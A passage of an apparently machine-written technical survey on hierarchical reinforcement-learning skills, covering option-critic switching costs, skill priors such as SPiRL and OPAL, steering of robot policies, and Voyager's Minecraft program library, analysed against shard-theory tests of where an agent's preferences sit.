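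Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, make the cost depend on how much the agent would give up by switching:

c(s,o) = max{0, Q(s,o) − max over o′ ≠ o of Q(s,o′)}

If the running option is worth 0.8 and the best alternative 0.6, the penalty for switching is 0.2. If the goal moves and the values change to 0.3 and 0.5, the penalty drops to zero. A network learns to predict this gap. Training the network to maximize reward instead would drive the penalty to zero everywhere, because any penalty lowers the total reward.

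The test task was Pinball, in which the agent guides a ball around obstacles to a target. When the target was moved after 250 episodes, agents with the new cost succeeded in 52 percent of the next ten episodes, compared with 18 percent for agents with a fixed cost. Designers therefore partly decide how long an agent keeps using a skill that worked before.

Both kinds of collapse also show that reward doesn't determine how an agent divides its decisions between selector and skills. When options last one step, μ makes every decision, and when one option runs throughout, that option's policy makes them all, but the agent could behave the same way in both cases.

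### Choosing what a skill should pursue

In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026), the controller sets a weight for each of several reward functions and decides how long to keep them, from 1 to 128 steps. A lower policy receives the weights as input and learns to maximize the weighted sum as though the weights would never change. The two levels learn together, but only the controller trains on the task reward.

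People write the reward functions in advance, so the skills are not unsupervised. For the dungeon game NetHack, Matthews and colleagues used five, which rewarded revealing new parts of the map, returning to a shallower level, improving armor, eating, and gaining experience. The controller could set the weight on each reward to one of three values, giving 243 combinations. The task itself was to reveal as much of the map as possible.

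In training runs of 40 billion steps, the method scored higher than a standard policy-gradient agent (PPO), PPO with some of the extra rewards added, and an earlier hierarchy whose controller picks one reward at a time. It was the only agent that often visited both early branches of the dungeon; reaching both can require going back up to find an entrance. It learned more slowly than the others at first and overtook them at about 5 billion steps, although researchers usually expect hierarchy to speed up learning.

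Klissarov and colleagues list better exploration and better credit assignment among the possible benefits of hierarchy. Credit assignment means working out which earlier decisions led to a result. Matthews and colleagues tried to separate the two benefits by varying the discount factors of PPO and the hierarchy's controller. The discount factor sets how far ahead each one looks, roughly 100 steps at 0.99 and 2,000 at 0.9995. PPO's score rose with its discount factor up to 0.9995 and collapsed beyond that. The hierarchy's score barely depended on its controller's discount factor, and even near 0.99 it outperformed PPO at 0.9995.

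The controller's advantage therefore doesn't seem to come from reasoning over long periods. Matthews and colleagues attribute it to exploration, partly because adding reward functions generally helped their method but hurt the earlier hierarchy. This argument is less direct, because more reward functions also let the agent represent better final behavior, which could raise its score without improving exploration.

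### Hierarchies from unlabeled recordings

A hierarchy of skills can also be learned from recordings that contain only observations, with no actions, rewards or skill labels. HiSD, the method in *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026), groups observations that look alike and are close together in time into segments, and gives each segment one of K labels. A text-compression algorithm then replaces each repeated pair of adjacent labels with a new symbol. If "collect wood" is often followed by "make workbench", the pair becomes a larger skill, which can itself become part of an even larger one.

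To turn these labels into behavior, Harvey and colleagues train a policy for each skill by imitation, which also requires the recorded actions. They train classifiers to recognize where each skill starts and stops. A larger skill runs its parts in order. A PPO agent then chooses among the skills, using the start classifiers to rule out any that don't fit the current state.

In Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, this agent learned to craft a wooden pickaxe almost perfectly within about 30,000 steps. Agents with only the basic skills did worse, and neither PPO with single actions nor plain imitation solved the task. The recordings came from a planner that was already good at such tasks, so the data already contained much of the useful structure. Recordings of 250 episodes with known actions were enough to reach an average reward of 0.94 out of 1.

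Minecraft was harder, and an agent using HiSD's skills collected a log in only half its attempts, compared with every attempt when the skills came from labels derived from the game's own records. HiSD also produced a different hierarchy for each of 500 recordings of the same task, because the compression algorithm treats every small error in the segments as a real difference.

### Where activation is located

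It makes sense to test the selector and the skill separately with the trigger check (does the situation itself start the unit?) and the influence check (does the unit shift the choice?).

| System | What starts a skill | What decides between skills |
|---|---|---|
| DIAYN with a meta-controller | The meta-controller, at fixed intervals | Preferences learned from task reward |
| DADS with a planner | The planner, at fixed intervals | Predicted task reward |
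| Option-critic | μ, when the previous option stops | Learned values, and the running option's β |
| Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces | The controller, for a length it sets | Weights learned from task reward |
| HiSD | PPO, or the end of the previous part of a larger skill | Preferences learned from task reward, limited by the starting classifiers |

DIAYN's skills fail the trigger check whether a random draw or a meta-controller starts them, and DADS skills fail it too. Neither kind has influence, because a skill that isn't running has no effect on what runs next.

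An option in option-critic has some influence over which option runs, through its stopping rule. If past reward has lowered β in a state, the option tends to keep running there when μ might have selected another. But the option can't start itself, and a learned initiation set wouldn't fully change this. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a version of option-critic that learns where each option may start, to keep one option from taking over. This restricts the selector's choices, as HiSD's starting classifiers do, but the selector still chooses among the options that may start.

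Within one of HiSD's larger skills, "make workbench" starts when "collect wood" ends, without a new decision. This is closer to a trigger, but it needn't involve wanting anything. The larger skill itself starts only when PPO selects it.

The weights in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* look more like shards, because food, armor and exploration can all affect behavior at once, to a degree that depends on the situation. However, the controller sets every weight, and it is trained only on the map reward. Food gets a high weight where pursuing it has helped the agent reveal more of the map. If the controller sets that weight to zero, the lower policy has no incentive to seek food, even when the character is hungry.

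Selectors easily pass the trigger check because their output changes with the state, but their influence comes from different sources. A trained controller's parameters determine which skill it selects, whereas the DADS planner has no basis for choosing among skills until someone supplies a reward function.

### Is the pair a shard?

The DADS planner picks a skill based on where it predicts the skill will lead, regardless of whether that skill has earned reward before. A new goal therefore changes its choices immediately. Someone who finds the separation between skill and selector artificial could define a shard as the skill together with the part of the selector that activates it, but with this planner, that combination fails the reinforcement check.

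The reply works better for a trained meta-controller. A skill combined with the controller's tendency to select it comes close to Pope and Turner's definition, as does an option combined with its entries in Q. But if each pair were a single motive, its two halves should be hard to separate, and experiments with frozen skills separate them easily. When Sharma and colleagues kept the skills and changed the goal, the ant went somewhere else, so the selector determined what it was trying to reach. The skills determined whether it could get there, since it no longer could after they kept the goals and replaced DADS skills with DIAYN skills.

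Skills still affect what an agent does, because a selector can only choose from the skills available. An ant without a skill for flipping over won't flip, whatever reward the planner receives. But the available skills only limit the agent's options and don't make it prefer any of them.

Agents that learn their skills and selector together don't allow such a clean swap, so the frozen-skill results can't settle where their preferences lie. An option-critic agent whose options have shrunk to single steps has all its preferences in μ, and one that relies on a single option has them all inside that option. In these cases, attributing motives to the selector and only competence to the skills describes how the designer divided the network, but may not describe how the agent works.

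Persistence after a goal changes doesn't establish that a shard is choosing the skill either, because any learner that updates its estimates gradually will show some persistence. A shard formed by past reward should keep steering the agent toward the old goal for a while, and option-critic agents did need time to recover when the goal moved in the four-rooms environment. But agents without options took longer.

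Stronger evidence would be a tendency to pursue a skill's own outcome even when the selector correctly predicted that the skill would earn less task reward. The selectors described here are unlikely to show this, because each ranks skills by a single task reward. A better candidate would be a selector that already favored certain skills in certain states before anyone set a task, as a skill prior learned from recordings does.

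## Skill priors learned from recorded behavior

Recordings of earlier behavior show what people or other agents usually did in each kind of situation, which a uniform skill distribution ignores. A skill prior, p(z|s), is a network that learns this before anyone sets a task. Pertsch, Lee and Lim (2020) introduced SPiRL (Skill-Prior RL) in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors* because the more behaviors the recordings contain, the more skills a higher-level policy has to try before it finds a useful one. A good prior would narrow the search. If a robot is holding the handle of a kettle, for example, lifting is a more promising skill to try than sweeping.

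### From recordings to a prior

SPiRL needs only recorded states and actions, without rewards or task labels. Training has four parts:

1. Cut a random stretch of H consecutive actions out of a recording. Each stretch is an example of a skill.
2. Train an encoder, q(z|a), to compress the actions into a distribution over z, a vector of ten numbers.
3. Train a decoder, p(a|z), to reconstruct the actions from a sample of z.
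4. Train a third network, p(z|s), to predict the encoder's output from the state in which the stretch began.

The second and third parts form a β-variational autoencoder, as in VALOR, but this one reconstructs the behavior instead of the label. A SPiRL skill therefore has to resemble something in the recordings.

The fourth part minimizes KL(q(z|a) ‖ p(z|s)), averaged over the recordings. With the two distributions in this order, the loss is large when the prior gives low probability to a skill that occurred, so the prior spreads out to cover all the skills recorded in similar states. Pertsch and colleagues tried flexible shapes for the prior, but a single Gaussian worked equally well.

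The decoder never receives the state. Once the agent has chosen z, it carries out all H actions whatever happens, so it can't recover from a slip partway through, as it could with a hallway option. Giving the decoder the starting state did not help exploration and sometimes made learning a task harder.

### The penalty for leaving the prior

For a new task, SPiRL trains a policy π(z|s) that selects a skill every H steps. Its objective is

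maximize E[Σ (r̃(s,z) − α KL(π(z|s) ‖ p(z|s)))]

where r̃ is the reward collected over the H steps and α sets the price of departing from the prior. With a uniform prior, the penalty reduces to the entropy bonus of soft actor-critic, the algorithm behind DIAYN.

The designer picks a target divergence δ. During training, the algorithm raises α when the policy's divergence from the prior is above δ and lowers it when the divergence is below δ. Pertsch and colleagues used a δ of 1 for navigating a maze and 5 for two tasks with robot arms. They also initialized the policy with the prior's weights.

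### A choice between two skills

For a single decision in which the value Q(s,z) of each skill is known, the best policy under this objective is

π(z|s) ∝ p(z|s) exp(Q(s,z)/α)

π*0.6 (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula for choosing actions near a reference policy, but with each action's advantage in place of Q. This doesn't change the result, because the two differ by an amount that is the same for all actions and cancels out.

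Suppose the prior gives two skills probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and their values are 1 and 2. With α = 1, the weights are 0.8e¹ = 2.17 and 0.2e² = 1.48, so the agent chooses the first skill with probability 0.60. With α = 0.5, the weights are 5.91 and 10.92, and the probability drops to 0.35.

| Setting | First skill (value 1) | Second skill (value 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | 0.80 | 0.20 |
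| Uniform prior, α = 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Learned prior, α = 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Learned prior, α = 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

With α = 1, the learned prior more than doubles the first skill's chances even though that skill is worth less. Below an α of about 0.72, the difference in value outweighs the prior. Taking logarithms shows why:

log π(z|s) = log p(z|s) + Q(s,z)/α + constant

The policy is a softmax over these sums. The prior term is larger for the first skill by log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, and the value term is larger for the second by 1/α. Because log p(z|s) enters the softmax as a subnetwork's activation does in *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory*, it can be described as a bid for a skill.

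The designer sets δ, which limits how far reward can move the policy away from the prior. The 0.60 policy diverges from the prior by 0.11 nats, and the 0.35 policy diverges by 0.47. If this were the agent's only decision, a δ of 0.11 would make α settle at 1.

### Mazes, blocks and a kitchen

Pertsch and colleagues tested SPiRL on three simulated tasks, each somewhat different from anything in the recordings:

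- **Maze:** 85,000 recordings from small random mazes, followed by a new maze four times as large, with a reward only near the goal.
- **Blocks:** 37,000 recordings of a scripted arm stacking up to three times in a row among five blocks, followed by a task of stacking as many of 11 blocks as possible.
- **Kitchen:** 400 recordings of a person operating a robot arm, followed by four manipulations in an order that never occurred in the recordings.

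The experiments compared SPiRL with soft actor-critic from scratch, an imitation policy fine-tuned on the task, a prior over single actions, and a policy that chose among the same skills without a prior. Only SPiRL reached the goal in the maze. In the block-stacking task, it stacked 3.5 blocks on average, compared with 1.5 for the best alternative. In example runs from the kitchen, SPiRL completed all four manipulations, while the single-action prior completed two and the policy using skills without a prior completed one. Neither skills nor priors were enough on their own, and choosing among skills without a prior was sometimes worse than learning from scratch.

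Another experiment tested whether the prior helps beyond giving the policy a good start. Pertsch and colleagues copied the prior's weights into the policy and then trained it with ordinary soft actor-critic. The entropy bonus quickly drove the policy away from the prior, and learning became much slower. Part of the prior's benefit therefore came from continuing to penalize the policy for departing from it.

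### Trigger and influence

Pertsch and colleagues nearly ran the trigger check when they compared how the methods explore. They left out the task policy and drew skills from the prior for a million steps, and the agent went through doorways and along hallways. When they drew skills uniformly, it often ran into walls. Unlike DIAYN's fixed distribution, the prior gives each skill a probability that depends on the state. The agent still draws skills at fixed intervals, and the decoder still does nothing until it receives a z. A skill therefore passes the check only when combined with its probability under the prior.

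This unit also influences which skill the agent picks, because the prior adds a term that doesn't depend on the task. In the worked example with α = 1, the agent usually picks a skill that it correctly expects to earn less reward than another. After training, the policy runs without the prior, so any remaining influence must come from the policy's own weights.

### Why the pull need not be a motive

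The prior fails the reinforcement check because it learns from how often behaviors occurred in the recordings, not from what rewarded the agent. When half the block-stacking data came from random actions, SPiRL stacked 2.0 blocks instead of 3.5, and when three quarters did, it stacked 1.0. The prior had learned to favor random actions as well as stacking, in proportion to how often each occurred.

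Reward has often shaped the demonstrators, so the prior contains the effects of their reinforcement. This helps explain why such priors are useful, and a defender of the shard interpretation could cite it in reply. But the agent copies the demonstrators' choice of actions, which may be compatible with many different aims.

In the maze, for instance, Pertsch and colleagues used one prior to train agents for three different goals, and all three reached their goals almost every time. The prior favored going through doorways, which helps an agent get almost anywhere. It maps a state to a distribution over z, but doesn't predict where each z leads or favor one destination over another.

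A skill prior most resembles a habit. If the value of the first skill in the worked example fell from 1 to 0, the prior would still add 1.39 to that skill's relative score. With α = 1, the agent would still choose it 35 percent of the time. Shard theory can accommodate such habits, since Udell's simplest shards are rote circuits. In Chan's terms, though, a skill prior is at most a shard of cognition, because no part of it has to be directed at an object such as juice.

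### Parrot and OPAL

*Parrot* (2020) learns a prior over single actions from successful trials at many tasks. Its network turns random noise into an action suited to the current scene, and a task policy then learns to choose the noise. The prior is built into the agent's controls, so the method needs no separate penalty. The network is also invertible, meaning that every action corresponds to some noise value. The agent can therefore still take an action that never appeared in the data, but it has to choose noise that random sampling would be very unlikely to produce.

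*OPAL* (Ajay, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) learns ten-step skills with a decoder that receives the state at every step, so the skills can react while they run. Its prior also affects the skills, because it penalizes the encoder for choosing a z that is hard to predict from the starting state. OPAL then labels the recordings with the encoder's z values and uses CQL, an algorithm that discourages choices the data doesn't support, to learn a task from recorded rewards without further practice.

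| Task | CQL success rate | CQL with OPAL |
|---|---|---|
| Ant in a medium maze | 53.7% | 81.1% |
| Ant in a large maze | 14.9% | 70.3% |
| Kitchen, undirected recordings | 52.4% | 69.3% |
| Kitchen, partly directed recordings | 50.1% | 80.2% |

OPAL did no better than CQL alone when its skills lasted only one step. Most of its improvement therefore came from using longer skills, which makes OPAL weaker evidence than SPiRL for the value of a prior.

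OPAL's skills also transferred to new tasks. Ajay and colleagues learned skills from expert recordings of picking up and placing objects, then trained a PPO policy to choose among them on the Meta-World benchmark. The success rate rose from 15.2 to 70.1 percent on ten manipulation tasks, and from 5.1 to 45.3 percent on 50 tasks.

### Priors in large robot policies

*Skill-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Acceleration from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2024) lists several methods that build directly on SPiRL. One, ASPiRe, learns separate priors from different datasets and weights them, so more than one prior can influence a decision. Another, SkiMo, adds a model of what each skill does and plans with it, much as DADS does.

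More recent work often starts from a large pretrained robot policy. A vision-language-action policy takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs an action chunk, which is a short sequence of commands. Many such policies generate the chunk by transforming random noise over several steps. The noise then serves as the latent variable z, and the pretrained network serves as both prior and decoder.

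Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, keep the large network frozen and train a small policy to choose its noise input, as Parrot does. They applied this to π0, a robot policy with 3.3 billion parameters. After 80 practice episodes on a real arm, it turned on a toaster in 18 of 20 attempts, up from 5 of 20. On a simpler arm task, the method raised a smaller policy's successes from 2 in 10 to 9 in 10. A standard method trained on the same ten demonstrations never succeeded.

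Other methods keep SPiRL's penalty but apply it to actions or action chunks. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalizes a vision-language-action policy for diverging from a frozen copy of itself, and *PAC-ACT* (2026) reduces the reward when a chunk differs from what the pretrained policy would have done. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025), constraining chunks like this is a simple way to get approximate skills without training two levels of policy.

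Some recent methods still use separate skill codes. *SkillPlug* (2026) extracts a library of them from robot trajectories. One loss term ties each code to how the robot moved and another pushes different skills apart, which combines imitation with an incentive similar to DIAYN's. *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (2026) learns its codes mostly from recordings without actions and uses a few labeled examples to connect them to physical control. A strong prior can also lead a policy to ignore what it observes. *From Abstraction to Instantiation* (2026) feeds a predicted course of action into the robot policy π0.5, but randomly removes it during training so that the policy keeps using its camera input.

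The robot policy π*0.6, from Amin and colleagues, comes closer to meeting the reinforcement check because it learns from its own successes and failures. A second network estimates how close the robot is to finishing the task, and training uses these estimates to mark each action as better or worse than expected. The policy receives the mark as an extra input, so running it with the input set to "better" favors actions that worked out well in similar situations. On some of the hardest tasks, including folding laundry and making espresso, this more than doubled the rate of completed work and roughly halved failures. Here reward does strengthen the robot's tendency to take a particular action in a given situation, although the same training also improves how well the robot carries out the action.

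### When the task needs rare behavior

A prior helps most when the new task calls for familiar behavior. With a Gaussian prior, a skill whose z is five standard deviations from the mean has a log density 12.5 lower than one at the mean, so it needs 12.5α more value to be equally likely. The agent also has to try the skill to learn that value, and an agent that follows the prior will seldom try it.

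Ajay and colleagues prove a bound on how much reward an agent can lose by acting only through OPAL's skills. Leaving out errors in learning the skills, it is

loss ≤ 2ξR ζ / ((1 − γᶜ)(1 − γ))

Here R is the largest possible reward per step, c is the length of a skill, and ξ is at least 1 and grows if the best policy visits states that are rare in the data. ζ ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how far the best policy's behavior is from typical behavior in the recordings. The bound grows as the needed behavior gets rarer, but it is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and skills of ten steps, it exceeds the largest possible loss once ζ passes about 0.1.

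In *Parrot*, a prior trained only on grasping failed on a pick-and-place task. Wagenmaker and colleagues found that their method could improve weak policies, provided those policies already showed some behavior that solved the task. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which fine-tunes a navigation policy, got better results without the KL penalty. Its explanation is that the policy could then adapt to obstacle arrangements underrepresented in the pretraining data.

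Imitation can make the problem worse by losing rare behavior that is in the data. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) proves that a policy trained to match demonstrations can fail to cover some of the demonstrator's actions, so later reinforcement learning cannot strengthen them. The paper instead trains the policy to reflect uncertainty about what the demonstrator would have done, which improved later learning without making the initial policy worse.

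*Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies by Steering Them* (Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest failures. On 62 simulated tasks chosen because π0.5 did poorly on them, the policy succeeded in 5.3 percent of attempts, often because it reached for a familiar object instead of the one in the instruction. In one scene, the instruction specified the butter at the front, but the policy picked up something else with all 32 random noise samples tried. A confident policy turns most noise into nearly the same motion, so choosing different noise changes little. *LoRN* (2026) reports a related difficulty with even larger policies that predict video along with actions. Existing methods for choosing the noise work poorly with the number of inputs in these policies.

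Gökmen and colleagues instead push the motion toward a target at every step between noise and action. They learn the possible pushes from unlabeled demonstrations. Much as in skill discovery, the objective is for each push to have a consistent effect across scenes and for different pushes to have different effects. With this method, the robot picked up the right object in the butter scene with 26 of the 32 samples, and success on the 62 tasks rose to 20.6 percent. The method multiplies the probability of each action chunk by a finite factor, so, like a KL penalty, it cannot raise the probability of a chunk that starts at zero.

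In the wrong reaches, a prior seems to outweigh the instruction. In a related test, π0.5 succeeded in 96.4 percent of attempts when the researchers reworded familiar instructions, but in only 26.6 percent when they moved the objects. A policy guided by the named object should have reached for it in its new position. Steering raised success with moved objects to 45.6 percent, so a lack of the necessary movements cannot explain all the failures. These results fit a prior for familiar motions in familiar scenes better than a prior for particular objects. But steering also supplied the target's position, so in some of the original failures the policy may have selected the right object and misjudged where it was.

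## Voyager and skills stored as programs

When a skill is a setting of a neural network, people usually have to run it to learn what it does. A skill stored as a program is easier to study because people can read it, and they can also give it to a different agent. In *VOYAGER*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) had an agent build a library of such programs in Minecraft, a video game with no fixed goal. Players gather materials and craft tools, and better tools let them gather rarer materials, so they usually progress from wood to stone, iron and diamond.

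Voyager learns without changing any network's weights. It consists of prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4, plus a store of JavaScript programs that grows as the agent plays.

### One task, from proposal to storage

A prompt gives GPT-4 the agent's inventory, position and surroundings, along with the tasks it has completed or failed. Later prompts add information such as the agent's health and hunger, as well as background facts about the game from the cheaper model GPT-3.5. GPT-4 replies with some reasoning and one short task. If the agent has a wooden pickaxe and some cobblestone, for example, the task might be "Craft 1 stone shovel".

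Voyager then searches its library. GPT-3.5 writes a general suggestion for solving the task, and an embedding model turns the suggestion, together with any feedback from the game, into a list of numbers. Each stored program has its own list, computed from a short description of what the program does. Texts with similar meanings have similar lists, so Voyager retrieves the five programs whose descriptions match best. In a test with 309 samples, the right program was among the five 96.5 percent of the time.

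GPT-4 receives these programs and a set of basic game functions, and writes a new program. In an example from the paper, the agent lacked the sticks for a stone shovel. The game functions returned a message that it needed two more sticks, and two more planks to make them. GPT-4 revised the program to check for sticks and planks first and to collect wood if necessary. Voyager also passes error messages to GPT-4. In another example, GPT-4 wrote a program to craft an "acacia axe", which doesn't exist in Minecraft, and changed it to a wooden axe after the error.

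After each run, a second instance of GPT-4 checks the agent's state to judge whether the task is complete. If it isn't, the second instance suggests a correction and the first tries again, for up to four rounds in total. Once a program passes, GPT-3.5 describes it in at most six sentences and Voyager stores it under that description. If all four rounds fail, Voyager adds the task to its list of failures and GPT-4 proposes another.

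The judge relies on indirect evidence, mostly the inventory. Its instructions treat rotten flesh as proof that the agent killed a zombie, and a full hunger bar as proof that it ate. An agent that was never hungry would pass the second test without eating. The judge also rejected real successes, for instance by not accepting spider string as evidence that the agent had killed a spider.

A single success also tests only the parts of a program that ran. One stored program crafts wooden planks. It checks the inventory for seven kinds of log, calls another program to mine one if there are none, and then crafts planks of the matching wood. But it looks up the kind of wood only once, before mining. If the agent starts with no logs, the program will mine one and then fail because the kind of wood is still unset. Running it a second time would work, since the log is now in the inventory.

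### Three runs with and without the library

Wang and colleagues ran each version of the agent three times, for up to 160 rounds of prompting. Voyager collected 63 different items on average. AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent that splits a goal into subgoals, averaged about 19 with the same model. The table gives the average number of rounds each agent needed to make its first tool of each kind, with the number of successful runs in parentheses.

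| Agent | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 6 (3 of 3) | 11 (3 of 3) | 21 (3 of 3) | 102 (1 of 3) |
| Voyager without its library | 7 (3 of 3) | 9 (3 of 3) | 29 (3 of 3) | none (0 of 3) |
| AutoGPT | 92 (3 of 3) | 94 (3 of 3) | 135 (3 of 3) | none (0 of 3) |

The paper's headline result is that Voyager made wooden tools 15.3 times as fast as AutoGPT. The library contributed almost nothing to this speedup, because Voyager needed only one more round without the library. Voyager took slightly longer to make stone tools with the library than without it.

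A library should help most with the later tools, but three runs per condition are too few to show that it did. The eight-round difference for iron tools is about as large as its standard error. For diamond tools, only one of the six runs succeeded, and even if the library made no difference, there would be a 50% chance that this run was one of the three with a library.

Reruns give a slightly better estimate of how often Voyager makes a diamond tool. In *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks*, Shi, Yuan and Liu (2026) ran Voyager's published code six times with the newer GPT-5-mini, and it made one in two runs. Their own system, which also repairs and merges its stored programs, succeeded in all six runs and needed 35 rounds on average. Without the repair step it failed in all three runs, so the advantage evidently came from improving the programs after storing them.

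### What each part contributed

Wang and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of Voyager and counted the items it collected. The largest drop came from replacing GPT-4's proposals with items drawn at random from a list of 101. The agent then found 93 percent fewer items, or about 4 instead of 63, because many tasks were too hard out of order. A fixed, handwritten sequence of tasks leading to a diamond also did worse than GPT-4's proposals.

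Removing the judge reduced the count by 73 percent, but some of that drop reflects fewer attempted tasks rather than the loss of accurate checking. Without a judge, the agent spent all four rounds on every task, so it could attempt at most 40 tasks in 160 rounds. A judge let it move on from an easy task after one round.

Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 for writing code also hurt performance, as the agent collected 5.7 times as many items with GPT-4. Without the skill library, the agent progressed about as quickly at first but tended to level off later. This is consistent with stored programs helping mainly with tasks that build on earlier ones.

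### What the game interface and GPT-4 supplied

Voyager controls the game through Mineflayer, an open-source JavaScript library whose functions find a route to a given position or craft an item from a recipe. It never learned to move, aim or recognize objects itself. Wang and colleagues added more functions, such as one that finds and mines blocks within 32 blocks of the agent and another that attacks an animal or monster and collects what it drops. They also let the agent keep its inventory when it died. Because Voyager relies on ready-made functions, they did not compare it with agents that play from screen images.

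GPT-4 also knew a lot about Minecraft before the first round. *Lomekwi* (2026), a paper on how agents discover tools, illustrates why this matters with the task of obtaining rotten flesh. The agent has to encounter a zombie, recognize that zombies drop rotten flesh, and then kill one. The chance of success is roughly the product of three probabilities:

P(success) = P(encounter) × P(recognize | encounter) × P(kill | recognize)

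If each of the three probabilities is 0.5, the agent succeeds one time in eight. If it already knows what zombies drop, the second probability is 1 and its chance of success doubles to one in four. A player facing an unfamiliar game wouldn't have that kind of knowledge.

Wang and colleagues compare Voyager's task proposals to novelty search and cite DIAYN as a precedent. Neither method requires anyone to specify which behaviors to learn. But DIAYN starts from random movements, whereas GPT-4 can propose a fishing rod because its training data described them. Because of gaps in that knowledge, GPT-4 sometimes proposed a copper sword, which didn't exist in the game, and wrote programs that tried to burn cobblestone as fuel.

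### Giving the library to AutoGPT

Wang and colleagues tested whether the library was useful beyond the run that produced it by putting agents with empty inventories in a new world and giving them four new tasks. Each agent had three attempts per task and up to 50 rounds per attempt. GPT-4 divided every task into subgoals for both Voyager and AutoGPT.

| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
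|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | none (0 of 3) | none (0 of 3) | none (0 of 3) | none (0 of 3) |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1 of 3) | 30 (1 of 3) | none (0 of 3) | 30 (2 of 3) |
| Voyager without its library | 36 (2 of 3) | 30 (3 of 3) | 27 (3 of 3) | 26 (3 of 3) |
| Voyager | 19 (3 of 3) | 18 (3 of 3) | 21 (3 of 3) | 18 (3 of 3) |

AutoGPT succeeded in 0 of 12 attempts on its own and 4 of 12 with Voyager's skill library. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of agents that act in the physical world, takes this as a sign that a library can remain useful without the agent that built it. The skills seem to transfer, since a different agent could use them for tasks that Voyager had not chosen.

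However, both agents ran on GPT-4 and used the same game functions. Only the procedure around the model differed, so the experiment doesn't show that the programs would help a different model.

The rest of Voyager also mattered more than the library for completing the tasks. Without the library, Voyager still succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts, and the library mainly reduced the number of rounds it needed, by between a fifth and a half. Unlike Voyager, AutoGPT had no judge. It treated a subgoal as complete whenever a program ran without an error, even if the program had not produced the item. The library may have helped AutoGPT partly because the programs in it had already passed a judge at least once.

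### Where the aim is

Voyager gets each new task by prompting GPT-4. The prompt states that the ultimate goal is to "discover as many diverse things as possible", and that the next task should be new and interesting but not too hard. It also rules out building a shelter, even at night, because the agent should keep exploring.

The programs contain nothing similar. One program, which catches five fish, makes a fishing rod if the agent has none, keeps looking until it finds water, and casts again if something interrupts it. It partly passes the direction check because it changes its means to reach the same outcome. But it runs only when something calls it, and it would still catch five fish if the agent's aim were to feed a village.

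Voyager's programs fail the trigger check almost by design, because the prompt for writing code forbids event listeners, which would let a program start itself in response to an event such as a monster appearing. The situation affects which programs Voyager retrieves, but retrieval only adds them to GPT-4's prompt, much as an initiation set makes an option available.

Retrieved programs have some influence on the code GPT-4 writes, because the prompt includes an instruction to reuse them as much as possible. But GPT-4 has already chosen the task by then. The prompt for choosing tasks includes the agent's state and past tasks but not the library, so a stored program can't make GPT-4 more likely to choose a task that would use it.

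Reinforcement also works differently in Voyager. A program has to succeed once to enter the library, but further successes don't make Voyager more likely to retrieve it. Completing a task, such as catching fish, makes GPT-4 less likely to propose it again, because Voyager keeps a list of completed tasks and prompts GPT-4 to repeat them only if necessary.

The agent's goal can also change without any change to the library. In the test with new tasks, the same kind of agent set out to make a compass because someone asked for one. In another demonstration, people proposed the tasks, and the agent built a house and a portal, even though Voyager's own prompt excludes building tasks.

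Voyager's aim arguably comes partly from GPT-4 as well as from the prompt, because GPT-4 has to decide what counts as "interesting". The poor results with random tasks show how much Voyager depends on that judgment. On this view, the preferences that the prompt leaves unspecified are in the model that selects tasks, not in the stored programs.

### Calling programs and learning from them

Wang and colleagues say that Voyager's abilities compound because new programs build on older ones. Later studies found less reuse than this suggests. In runs with a small open-weight model, Shi and colleagues found that almost none of Voyager's stored programs were ever called by another.

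*Better, Faster, Stronger* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted Voyager to Crafter, a simpler survival game, and counted the pairs of stored functions in which one called the other. These were about one in 2,000 of the possible pairs, compared with one in seven for the paper's own system. The measure exaggerates the difference if Voyager's library is larger, because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of functions.

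Results in mathematics are similar. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined two systems reported to gain accuracy by building libraries of proofs or functions. The systems almost never reused what they had stored. Most of the improvement seemed to come from correcting their own errors and comparing several attempts at the same problem. A follow-up on one of the systems, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), found no direct reuse of stored lemmas.

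Yet Voyager solved the four new tasks faster with its library. Programs that never call one another can still help in two ways. The agent can call them directly, or GPT-4 can use a retrieved program as a worked example and write something similar. An experiment with web agents helps to separate these uses.

### Program libraries for websites

Many online tasks share steps such as searching for a product, so websites seem a good place for reusable programs. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*, introduced Agent Skill Induction (ASI), which learns while it works on users' requests. When a language model judges that the agent has completed a request, ASI turns parts of the recorded actions into Python functions. It then tests them:

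1. Rewrite the recorded actions so that they call the new functions.
2. Delete everything after the last such call, including any step that sends the user the answer.
3. Run what remains, and let the agent finish the task itself.
4. Store the functions that the run used if the task succeeds again and every function call changed the page.

Step 2 matters because the recording already contains the right answer, so a test that replayed that step as well would succeed even if the new functions did nothing. Only 15.6 percent of attempts to add functions passed.

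On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on simulated websites, ASI raised the success rate of an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.7 to 40.4 percent, a relative increase of 23.5 percent. A similar method that stores skills as text reached 36.3 percent.

On the shopping site, Wang, Gandhi and colleagues varied the form of the skills and whether the agent could call them:

| Skills | How the agent used them | Success rate |
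|---|---|---|
| Untested text | Read as notes | 32.6% |
| Tested programs | Read as notes | 36.4% |
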